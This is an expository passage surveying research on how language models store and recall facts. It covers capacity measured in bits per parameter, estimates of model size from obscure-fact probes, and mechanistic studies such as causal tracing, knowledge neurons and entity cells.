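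If the keys and values point in random directions, the number of parameters needed to store F facts with F possible answers grows in proportion to F log F. No design can do fundamentally better, because there are F^F ways to assign answers to F keys, and specifying one of them takes F log₂ F bits. That is about 10,000 bits for a thousand facts and about 20 million for a million facts. Each fact takes about twice as many bits in the larger set because its answer has to be distinguished from a thousand times as many others. Real language models have clustered vectors, which increase the number of parameters needed.

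Garcia and colleagues also put such layers inside a one-layer transformer, where attention has to find the subject among meaningless tokens and pass it on. The MLP layer receives only an approximate key. Even when it stored every fact by their definition, the transformer often answered wrongly until the margins were well above zero. This suggests one way a real model's answers could depend on wording. Two prompts about the same subject may produce slightly different keys, and the model might recall a fact with a small margin from one key but not the other.

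It's less clear what we can learn about trained models from the construction. Garcia and colleagues prove that almost any MLP layer can be rewritten as an associative memory, but this follows from algebra and would hold even for a layer that contained no facts. Their best version, which fits all three matrices to the facts, needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained layer when the layer is on its own, and up to 3 times as many when it is inside the transformer. Training evidently produces an arrangement that needs fewer parameters, but nobody has a formula for it.

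They could even change 10% of the facts almost flawlessly by replacing the MLP layer. But that layer stored all the facts in the test and did nothing else, whereas a pretrained model's facts are spread over many layers.

### Counting knowledge in bits

The number of bits needed to store a fact depends on how many answers are possible. In the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li invented, a birth date has 200 possible years, 12 months and 28 days, which makes 67,200 combinations. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 67,200 bits, or about 16. If a parameter can hold two bits, one birth date takes up about eight parameters, and the birth dates of 100,000 people take up about 800,000.

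The other attributes add 7.6 bits for the city, 8.2 for the university, 6.6 for the major, 8.0 for the employer and 1 for the pronoun, bringing the total to 47.6 bits per person. The work city adds nothing because it follows from the employer. Storing which 100,000 of the 160 million possible names exist adds about 10.6 bits per person. That makes roughly 5.8 million bits for all 100,000 people, or 2.9 million parameters.

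The small model that answered only 9.7% of questions about these people had 88 million parameters, not counting those for vocabulary the biographies never used. It had room for about thirty times as many people, so lack of space can't explain its low score.

A model can also learn part of a fact, and its loss shows how much it has learned. If it gives the right birth date a probability of 1/4, its loss is 2 bits, so it has learned 14 of the date's 16 bits.

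### Two bits per parameter

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, published in 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li used this method to measure capacity. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million people, rewording each biography every time it appeared. After training on each person 1,000 times, the best models stored slightly over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Models with slightly more capacity than the facts required learned nearly all of them. Capacity per parameter was about the same for deep and shallow networks and for facts of very different lengths.

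Less favourable conditions lowered the figure:

| Condition | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| The same, parameters rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| The same, parameters rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, with seven-eighths junk text | about 0.05 |
| The same, with a marker on the useful text | about 0.5 |

Rounding the parameters after training makes a model smaller and cheaper to run. Developers train in 16-bit precision, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that reducing this to 8 bits did no measurable harm, so an 8-bit parameter can hold a quarter of its theoretical maximum as usable knowledge. At 4 bits, much of the knowledge was gone, though they tried only one method of rounding. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes a similar loss in small language models, which after severe rounding still wrote rare words that they could no longer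 define.

The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the average one appeared less than once. The model learned almost nothing about these people, so the junk didn't fill up the parameters, but it slowed the learning of everything else. When each useful fact appeared 1,000 times in training, most of the damage disappeared. Junk that kept repeating biographies of the same thousand people did no harm.

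The remedy was to begin every useful text with the same special token, as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia article. The model learned to make more use of the texts with this token, without being told what the token meant, and the loss of capacity shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

The matrices of attention heads can evidently store facts too, which fits badly with the idea that facts belong in MLP layers. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed the MLP layers entirely, the models still reached about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, although they did clearly worse after 100.

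These capacity figures don't guarantee that the stored facts can be retrieved. Models trained on a single fixed biography per person had only slightly lower capacity, yet such models can answer almost no questions. Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed that models trained on varied biographies could, after fine-tuning, answer questions about nearly everything they had stored. Only models at the very limit of their capacity lost some accuracy.

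They estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. The comparison is rough because they guessed how much knowledge a page of text contains. If it is even nearly right, the 8-billion-parameter model of Lin and colleagues had enough room for Wikipedia. But a trillion tokens is only enough to restate Wikipedia about 170 times, so a fact that one article mentions once would get about that many exposures. The model's modest score therefore seems more likely to be due to too little repetition than to too little space.

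### Why another measurement gives 3.6 bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at a higher figure by training models on random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Since no token helps predict another, a model can predict the tokens better than chance only by memorising them.

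They measured this by compression. A model that predicts the data well lets the data be stored in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved is the amount memorised. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models with up to 20 million parameters. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

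Morris and colleagues count every bit of every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn English sentences and to recognise the same fact in many wordings. Morris and colleagues also trained their models on noise for much longer than Allen-Zhu and Li trained theirs. About 36,000 sequences would have filled the largest model for which they list a capacity, and a full training run would have presented each sequence more than 50,000 times.

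*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also used random sequences, but stored them in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a finished model. The highest capacity measured for the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B was 2.00 bits per parameter. That is a lower bound, partly because training was short and partly because the measure excluded sequences the adapter had only partly learned. Capacity therefore depends on more than the kind of data, and neither 2 nor 3.6 bits per parameter should be treated as a universal constant.

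The lower figure is more useful for a knowledge base because Allen-Zhu and Li measured something much closer to facts that a person could query. A random sequence contains nothing to ask about, and a model that has memorized one can only continue it from its beginning.

Even at the higher figure, a model could store only a small part of its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, about a two-thousandth of that amount. Models they trained on real text memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. As the dataset grew further, the models memorised less of each passage and learned more of what passages had in common. A well-known fact, such as the capital of France, would largely fall into this shared part, because the measure of memorisation excludes whatever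 a reference model trained on much more text could also predict.

### Estimating a model's size from obscure facts

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the number of parameters in their models. If each fact takes up a fixed amount of space, the number of facts a model knows should roughly indicate its size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried to estimate size this way with 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning, such as the year a little-known museum was founded. The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity. Li assigned most of them to a tier according to the smallest of six reference models that could answer them.

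After 89 ambiguous or faulty questions were removed, Li tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Scores rise this slowly because a few facts are very common on the internet and a great many are rare. Larger models know more of the rare facts, but each step towards rarer facts takes far more parameters than the last.

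Part of this relation results from how the tiers were chosen, because larger models were used to decide which questions counted as hard. The fit hardly changed when Li left out each model in turn, but this check doesn't remove that effect. Scores on SimpleQA, which wasn't designed for this purpose, are more reassuring. They rose with size almost as regularly in the ten open models for which developers had published them.

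Estimating a model's size from its score is much less exact. For open models of known size, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% of estimates were within a factor of 2. A range that is right 90% of the time has to extend by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and found two problems. The code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After correcting both, they estimated about 1.5 trillion but warned against taking that figure literally. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the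 size of closed models, and later dropped the penalty for wrong answers, which had produced the negative scores. Estimates that change this much with the scoring are of very little use for any single closed model.

The broader pattern among open models held up better. Newer models did not recall more of these facts than older ones of the same size, and Sturb and LawrenceC got this result each of the several ways they tested it. Over the same period, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two percentage points a month for models of a given size. Developers have found ways to improve reasoning without adding parameters, but apparently not ways to increase the number of facts a model can recall.

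The results also agree with an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that used under a tenth of its parameters at a time still stored about three-quarters as much per parameter as an ordinary one. In Li's data, the total number of parameters likewise predicted a model's score better than the number used for each token.

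A model can score low even when its weights store the facts, because it may decline to answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, below the 72.6% of the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for the older model. The newer model may store just as many facts but have a higher threshold for answering.

Models can also know some facts about a thing much better than others. For the most prominent places and institutions in Li's test, models correctly answered 73% of questions about names but only 47% of questions about founding years. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that thousands of texts mention a famous bridge by name, but very few of them give the year it opened. A model learns each fact about the bridge separately, and learns it better the more often the training text repeats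 it.

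## What happens inside the model between the question and the answer?

To complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", a model has to find what its parameters hold about Merkel, register that the sentence asks for a language, and bring the two together at the last position. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how this happens. Applied to Merkel, their account runs as follows:

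1. Attention heads gather the pieces of the name at its last token.
2. Early MLP layers add attributes of the person to the vector there, perhaps "German", "chancellor" and "Berlin".
3. The relation, "mother tongue", reaches the last position of the prompt.
4. Attention heads in higher layers extract "German" from the name's vector and bring it to the last position.

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes largely the same sequence as the standard account of recall. Later work supports the general order but has changed much of the detail, especially in the last step.

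### Following a name through the layers

Geva and colleagues studied two older open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). For each model, they used about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by".

Their main method, attention knockout, stops information from passing directly from one token position to another. If the answer becomes much less likely when the path from the name to the last position is blocked in certain layers, the model must normally move important information along that path in those layers. They blocked attention in several neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in a single layer could pass in the next.

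To test the first step, they let the last position read only one token of the name. The model usually still made the same prediction if this was the name's last token, but the probability of the answer typically fell by 50% to 100% if it was an earlier one. This fits the direction of attention, which lets the position of "Merkel" draw on "Angela" but not the other way round.

For the second step, Geva and colleagues took the vector at the name's last token and converted it into a score for each token, as the model does after its final layer. They measured what share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. In the higher layers, the share came close to 50%. For Iron Man, the tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers at that position reduced the share by about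 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. The facts therefore seem to come mostly from the MLP layers, which fits the view of these layers as key-value memories.

However, this test counts words related to the subject, whether or not they reflect facts about it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Converting a vector from the middle of the network into words is also only approximate, and it works poorly in early layers.

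For the third and fourth steps, they blocked the last position from reading either the name or the rest of the sentence, which contains the request. Blocking the rest of the sentence lowered the probability of the answer most in earlier layers, by 35% to 45%. Blocking the name lowered it most in the middle and upper layers, by up to 60%. So the last position receives the request first and information about the subject later. They found the same range of layers for the name whether it came before or after the request.

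The 60% drop is partly an artefact, because these models depend heavily on reading the first token of a text, whatever it is, and the name often comes first. When the last position could still read the first token, blocking the rest of the name lowered the probability by at most 40%. The two peaks remained in separate layers.

### The request arrives before the subject

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the order more directly by copying the vector at the last position from one prompt into another, in four newer models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, inserting the vector from a prompt about France's language into a prompt about France's capital reliably changed the answer from "Paris" to "French" starting at layer 10. Inserting the vector from a prompt about Japan's capital did not reliably change "Paris" to "Tokyo" until layer 20.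 Across the four models, the gap was 10 to 16 layers.

Changing the country and the relation at once reveals more. Suppose the model is completing a sentence about the capital of France, and the inserted vector comes from a sentence about the language of Japan. When the vector was inserted in the middle layers, the model usually answered "French", because the vector carried over the request for a language and the model applied it to France. In late layers, the model answered "Japanese", because the vector already contained the answer.

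The model had information about the country long before that, but at a different position. When Agarwal instead replaced the vector at the country's own token in early and middle layers, the answer changed to match the new country in 90% to 100% of cases. Five of his eight kinds of prompt concerned words, such as the plural of "cat", rather than facts, so the order may be a general feature of how models fill in blanks.

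### Extracting the answer

Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the attention output at the last position, converted into words, ranked the model's eventual answer first. In GPT-2, extraction occurred in at least one layer for 68.2% of the sentences, but for only 30.2% when the last position could not attend to the name. Extraction involved selecting the answer from many candidates, since it ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens suggested by the name's vector. MLP layers at the last position also produced the answer for 31.3% of the sentences, sometimes after attention had already done so.

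In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2, the parameters of an attention head themselves linked part of the name to the answer. One head linked "iPod" to "Apple". Another linked "Sven" to "Swedish" and "von" to "German", associations that let a model guess a person's language from their name. So attention heads store some associations themselves, in addition to moving facts that MLP layers have looked up. The division of work between attention and MLP layers may also depend on the model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early MLP layers matter most for recall in GPT-type models, whereas attention matters more in Qwen models.

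### An attempt to explain the lookup neuron by neuron

The second step, in which MLP layers turn a name into facts, most resembles consulting a database. In *Fact Finding* (2023), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out how this works in detail. They chose the narrow task of naming the sport of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and kept only athletes for whom it gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

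One study of how a model recalls an athlete's sport first removed as much of the network as possible without losing the answers. The first two layers gather the name, the next five MLP layers look up the sport, and attention heads about halfway through the network extract it. One head was so important that a simple readout calculated from its weights could replace everything from its layer onwards, and 98% of the answers were still right. The study then removed all text before the name and all attention after the first two layers. Accuracy was still 94% with enough MLP layers, and 85% with only the five that look up the sport.

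Removing the text before the name had so little effect because the model retrieves the sport whenever it processes the athlete's name, whether or not anyone has asked for it. A database query normally fetches only the field it names, whereas the model retrieves various facts about the person and later selects the ones the sentence needs.

For athletes with two-token names, the first two layers do little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the last name. This makes the lookup harder than it sounds. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but adding their two vectors gives exactly the same sum as adding those of "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". A readout that only takes weighted sums must therefore give the two real players the same total score as the two invented ones. To tell them apart, the network needs a step that responds to a combination of names,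 such as a neuron that computes

max(0, m + j − 1)

where m is 1 if the first name is Michael and j is 1 if the last name is Jordan, and both are otherwise 0. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everybody else.

The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons like this work side by side, each recognising some names and adding everything the model knows about those people. Google DeepMind's team found three kinds of evidence against it:

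- If the neurons worked side by side, cutting the connections between the five MLP layers should have done no harm, but accuracy dropped.
- For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. The only pair with a moderate overlap was the year he entered the NBA draft and a year he played in the Olympics.
- The neurons that fed the extraction head did only a small part of the work of combining the names themselves, typically about 23%. Earlier layers had already done the rest.

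The team also considered a two-stage process. The first layers would scramble each name into a code unrelated to any other, so that Michael Jordan no longer resembled Michael Smith, and later layers would look up the code. A probe should then fail to find the sport in the early layers and suddenly succeed in later ones, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly. The early layers also responded more strongly to known names than to unknown combinations of the same names, which pure scrambling would not explain. However, the MLP layers largely broke up the simple sums of first and last names. A looser version of the idea may be right, but the team could not find a good way to test it.

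One neuron did have a fairly clear role. It was usually more active for baseball players than for other athletes, and switching it off raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "goalkeeping". Even in its clearest role, the neuron represents the category of baseball players rather than information about any one player.

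The team stopped there and considered that they had mostly failed at their original goal. The reason may lie more in the nature of facts than in the method. Nothing about the name Tim Duncan implies basketball, so no rule connects the two, and training can settle on any arrangement of parameters that gives the right outputs. A researcher can then show that five layers turn a name into a sport, and read the sport off afterwards, without being able to identify where the model "looked it up".

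### Several weak signals add up

Geva and colleagues described the last position as using the relation to select the right attribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less selective process in Pythia 2.8B. They studied 106 prompts covering ten relations. Because every component adds its output to the residual stream, they could calculate each component's direct contribution to the score of each possible answer. For attention heads, they also separated the contribution of the name from that of the request.

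Some attention heads attend to the person's name and promote facts about that person, regardless of which fact is requested. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still promotes "basketball". Other heads attend to the words that specify the request and promote many answers of the right kind, such as many different sports, mostly regardless of the player. A third group does both, and MLP layers at the last position also promote answers of the right kind. The right answer scores highest because it is the only one promoted both as a fact about the person and as an answer of the right kind.

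With invented numbers for Merkel, it might look like this:

| Possible answer | Score from the name | Score from "mother tongue" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Berlin | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| French | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Neither source can determine the answer alone, but together they put "German" two points ahead. Because the model turns scores into probabilities exponentially, "German" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as either of the others.

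The real margins within one head can be much smaller. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one head that reads both the name and the request added 1.082 to the score of "games" and 1.026 to that of "basketball" based on the request. It added about 0.27 to "games" and 0.397 to "basketball" based on the name. This put "basketball" just ahead, by 1.427 to 1.354.

Across all prompts, attention heads reading mainly the name supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, heads reading mainly the request 24%, heads reading both 27%, and MLP layers 30%. Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that worked against the answer, so these figures are only a rough guide to importance. The highly ranked wrong answers are perhaps more persuasive evidence. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the model ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. Belgium fits the request for a country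 but not the Eiffel Tower, and Paris is the tower's city rather than its country. A database lookup that found the right record and field would return only "France".

This seems to describe Pythia 2.8B better than a selective query does, but it may not hold for other models. Even in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, one head that read only the request promoted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. Earlier heads had already copied information about the player to the words of the request, and the head lost this ability when the copying was blocked. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) also found more selection in four newer models. Different heads read from the subject when the relation changed, and the models' answers depended on those heads. Larger and newer models may well combine selection with addition.

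More than one route through the layers may also lead to the same fact, according to *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026).

### Separating the request from the fact

When the vector at the end of a question influences the answer, it might already contain the answer or only information about what to retrieve. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers.

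They recorded the vector at the end of the question for six countries, two each from Africa, Asia and Europe. They averaged the vectors for each continent and used the directions in which the averages differed as a measure of the retrieved fact. For a pair of countries, such as Kenya and China, they then subtracted one country's vector from the other's and removed the parts along the continent directions and along a direction associated with choosing between two listed items. What remained mostly reflected which country the question was about, and they treated it as the request.

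They tested this on 24 new pairs of countries, using different wordings from the one they had used to calculate the request direction. The model preferred the right continent on all 96 questions. At every layer, the request direction correctly showed which of the two countries the question named. But changing it had a detectable effect on the answers only from layer 28 onwards, more than two-thirds of the way through the network.

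The effect was strongest at layer 32, where Wei and colleagues compared three changes:

| Change to the vector at layer 32 | Questions where the model then preferred the other country's continent |
|---|---|
| Delete the request, by moving it halfway between the two countries | 0 of 96 |
| Reverse the request, so that it points to the other country | 15 of 96 |
| Replace the whole vector with the one for the other country | 96 of 96 |

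Deleting the request lowered the model's confidence in the right continent more than random changes of the same size did. Reversing the request moved the continent information in the final layer towards the other country's continent. So the request can steer what the model retrieves, even at this depth. However, the experiment did not show that the model still depends on the request there, because the effect of deletion on the later continent information was too uncertain.

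Fifteen out of 96 is a small share, probably because most of the retrieval had already happened. By layer 28, the vector was closer to the right continent than to the other country's continent for 96.9% of the questions. Retrieval also appears to be gradual, since the figure was already 69.8% at layer 21, compared with 50% for guessing. The numbered steps at the start of this section make recall look tidier than it is, because in this model the request was still growing stronger while the model was retrieving the fact.

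Wei and colleagues also compared Qwen with a Llama and a Gemma model of similar size, using questions that named two countries and asked about the first or the second. In all three models, removing a general "first or second" direction did less damage in later layers than in earlier ones, while removing the continent information continued to do damage. It looks as though later layers rely less on the request and more on the fact. But when they calculated a separate "first or second" direction for each pair of countries in Qwen, removing it still did damage in late layers. These removals were also about five times as large, so it isn't clear whether the direction or the size made the difference. The stages of recall that researchers find therefore depend partly on how they measure them.

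Wei and colleagues measured the difference between "Africa" and "Asia" in questions that asked for the continent's name, then applied it to questions that asked for an adjective. All three models shifted from "African" towards "Asian", so the two forms of the answer seem to draw on the same retrieved fact, as they would in a knowledge base. When the prompt assigned an arbitrary code to each continent, such as "dax" for Africa, the method worked for only one of the eleven sets of codes that the models could use correctly.

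### What the account leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the first token of a short answer. Geva and colleagues counted "Wash" as the answer where the full answer was "Washington", and Chughtai and colleagues chose facts whose answers could mostly be identified from the first token. A longer answer, such as a full date or the title of a book, takes several runs of the model. The model might retrieve the whole answer at the start or use the previous words to help find each new one, and these experiments can't show which it does.

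The account also assumes that a subject and a relation determine one answer. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several right answers, depending on the year. Niwa and colleagues studied prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in models with about 8 billion parameters. They found that the year affects the answer by two routes. Information about the year passes to the tokens of the name in the early and middle layers, and directly to the last position from the middle layers onwards. For most prompts, the models used both routes.

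They also took the vector for the subject's name from a prompt about one year and inserted it into the same prompt about another year. Overall, the score rose for the answer that was right in the first year, fell for the one that was right in the second, and hardly changed for the subject's answers from other years. A general shift towards the first year, calculated from other subjects, had at most about a quarter of the effect. So the text before a name can change which facts the model retrieves about the subject, even though it made little difference to an athlete's sport. These facts are still only triplets with a date attached, and the experiments covered nothing like the causes of a war or the plot of a novel.

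A larger gap is that every experiment described here made the model answer at once, while many people now use models that think first. Such a model can write "Merkel grew up in East Germany" and then use that sentence as part of its prompt. Some of the answer would then come from text the model can read, and it would have several chances to retrieve a fact instead of one. Agarwal lists free-form reasoning among the things he did not test. Niwa and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to reason at length, but they only had it complete sentences.

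The experiments also dealt almost entirely with facts that the models got right, because researchers need a correct answer to test what destroys it. Researchers can explain fairly well how a small model gets from "Angela Merkel" to "German", but they know much less about which step has gone wrong when it fails.

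## Does each fact have its own place in the network?

If a model answers that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German and Emmanuel Macron's is French, some of its parameters must account for the difference. There might be few enough of them for a researcher to locate where the model stores Merkel's mother tongue, or there might be millions, each involved in thousands of other facts. Two influential studies from the early 2020s suggested that language models come close to storing each fact in one place, as a database would.

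### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tried to trace single facts to a few neurons. They used BERT-base, a smaller version of the model that Petroni and colleagues had tested, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the search works like this:

1. Give the model "The capital of Ireland is ___" and note the probability of "Dublin".
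2. Set one neuron's activation at the blank to zero, raise it to its normal value in 20 steps, and add up how much the probability of "Dublin" changes along the way. The total is the neuron's score.
3. Do this for every neuron and keep those that score more than a fifth as high as the best one.
4. Repeat with other wordings, about nine per fact, and keep only the neurons that turn up for most of them.

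The score is simpler than it looks. Let P(x) be the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is x, and let a be its normal activation. Then

score = a · ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt = P(a) − P(0)

If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 when the neuron is set to zero, the neuron scores 0.15, so the method amounts to ablating one neuron at a time.

Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact in BERT, mostly in the top layers. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen only because they were very active had almost no effect. The knowledge neurons also responded to text taken from the web. Those for Ireland's capital were most active for sentences that call Dublin the capital, and much less active for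 one that calls it an iconic destination.

Dai and colleagues' figure of about four neurons per fact means very little, because they adjusted the threshold in the last step until the average lay between two and five. Zeroing these neurons left the right answer with about 70% of its original probability, so it did not erase the fact as deleting a database record would.

Different facts also shared neurons. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations. Some of the neurons for Ireland's capital therefore probably relate to capitals in general. Some sharing was unavoidable, because the test set contained 27,738 facts, which at 4.13 separate neurons each would take about 115,000 neurons, and BERT-base has 36,864.

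### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, started from activations instead of neurons. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
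3. The last run uses the same noise but restores one saved vector, at one position and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that vector carried information the model needed.

They did this for 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention output recovered only 1.6.

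Meng and colleagues also tested what the MLP layers contributed by restoring a vector as before while holding the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers now had no effect, while restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Evidently, the name's vector has to pass through working MLP layers in the middle of the network, after which it contains the information needed for the answer.

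Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well, which makes their claim less local than people often think. To test the idea, they calculated a small change to one layer's matrix that would give a subject a new attribute, such as a location in Paris for the Space Needle. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This result seemed to show where the model keeps its facts.

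### A successful edit can happen almost anywhere

If tracing finds the place where a model stores a fact, editing that place should work better than editing elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly, traced each one, and edited each one separately at nine layers.

An edit's score was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If the new answer's probability rises from 0.02 to 0.99, the score is 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. At layer 6, where editors normally intervene in this model, edits worked slightly worse for facts that tracing had placed there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Tracing had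 placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editors could change facts by intervening in layers 4 to 9.

The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Most of the variation explained by the choice of layer must therefore be the difference between the last layer and all the others, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But if an editor can overwrite a fact from almost any layer, as these scores suggest, a successful edit at one layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there before.

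Hase and colleagues also tried four variants of the editing task, looking for a connection between tracing results and editing success. Tracing was somewhat informative in a variant that closely copied tracing itself, where the model received a noisy name and the edit had to restore the right answer. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

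Causal tracing can still be right about activations. Meng and colleagues measured where a vector carries information about the answer, but an editor needs to know where changing the parameters will control the answer, which may be a different place. For example, an editor can make layer 6 add a vector for "Paris" that is strong enough to outweigh whatever the other layers add for "Seattle", without changing the parameters in those layers.

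Other researchers doubted that knowledge neurons hold knowledge. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu and colleagues showed in 2024 that the same editing methods can also change a model's grammar, such as whether it uses "this" or "these" with a given noun. They argued that MLP layers store patterns in how words occur, and that such patterns are not knowledge. The first claim is persuasive, but the second depends on what counts as knowledge. A pattern that reliably links Ireland to Dublin across many wordings would satisfy some definitions.

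Chen and colleagues raised a more specific objection in *Knowledge Localization: Mission Not Accomplished?* (2025). They found that, for many facts, different wordings of a question led to different neurons. They proposed that these neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, and that attention helps select them. The search by Dai and colleagues was unlikely to reveal this, because its last step discards neurons that depend on the wording.

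### A neuron for Barack Obama

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) revived, in a different form, the idea that a few neurons matter a great deal. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, they looked for neurons that respond to one person, place or thing, whatever the sentence says about it. They called these neurons entity cells, after an old hypothesis in neuroscience that a single brain cell might respond only to a person's grandmother.

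They searched seven open models for the cells of 200 popular entities. For Donald Trump, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted each activation into a number of standard deviations above or below the neuron's usual level, and ranked the neurons by

S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

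A neuron whose activation averages 10 scores 100 if the spread is 1 but only 20 if the spread is 5, because its activation then depends too much on the rest of the prompt. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate cell.

The search covered all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but 99% of the candidates were in the first six. The candidate for Barack Obama was a neuron in layer 2. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and "Paris" written in several scripts also led to a single neuron. Of the 200 entities, 190 still had the same top neuron after further training turned the model into an assistant.

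Yona and colleagues tested whether recall depends on these neurons by multiplying their activations by factors as low as −3. When they multiplied the activation of Obama's neuron by −3, a normalised score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 candidates, this kind of test impaired recall of the entity while the model otherwise kept working.

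Multiplying by −3, though, makes the neuron subtract three times what it would normally add, which may push the vector away from Obama and towards somebody else. A loss under this treatment is therefore weaker evidence that the model depends on the neuron than the same loss with the neuron set to zero.

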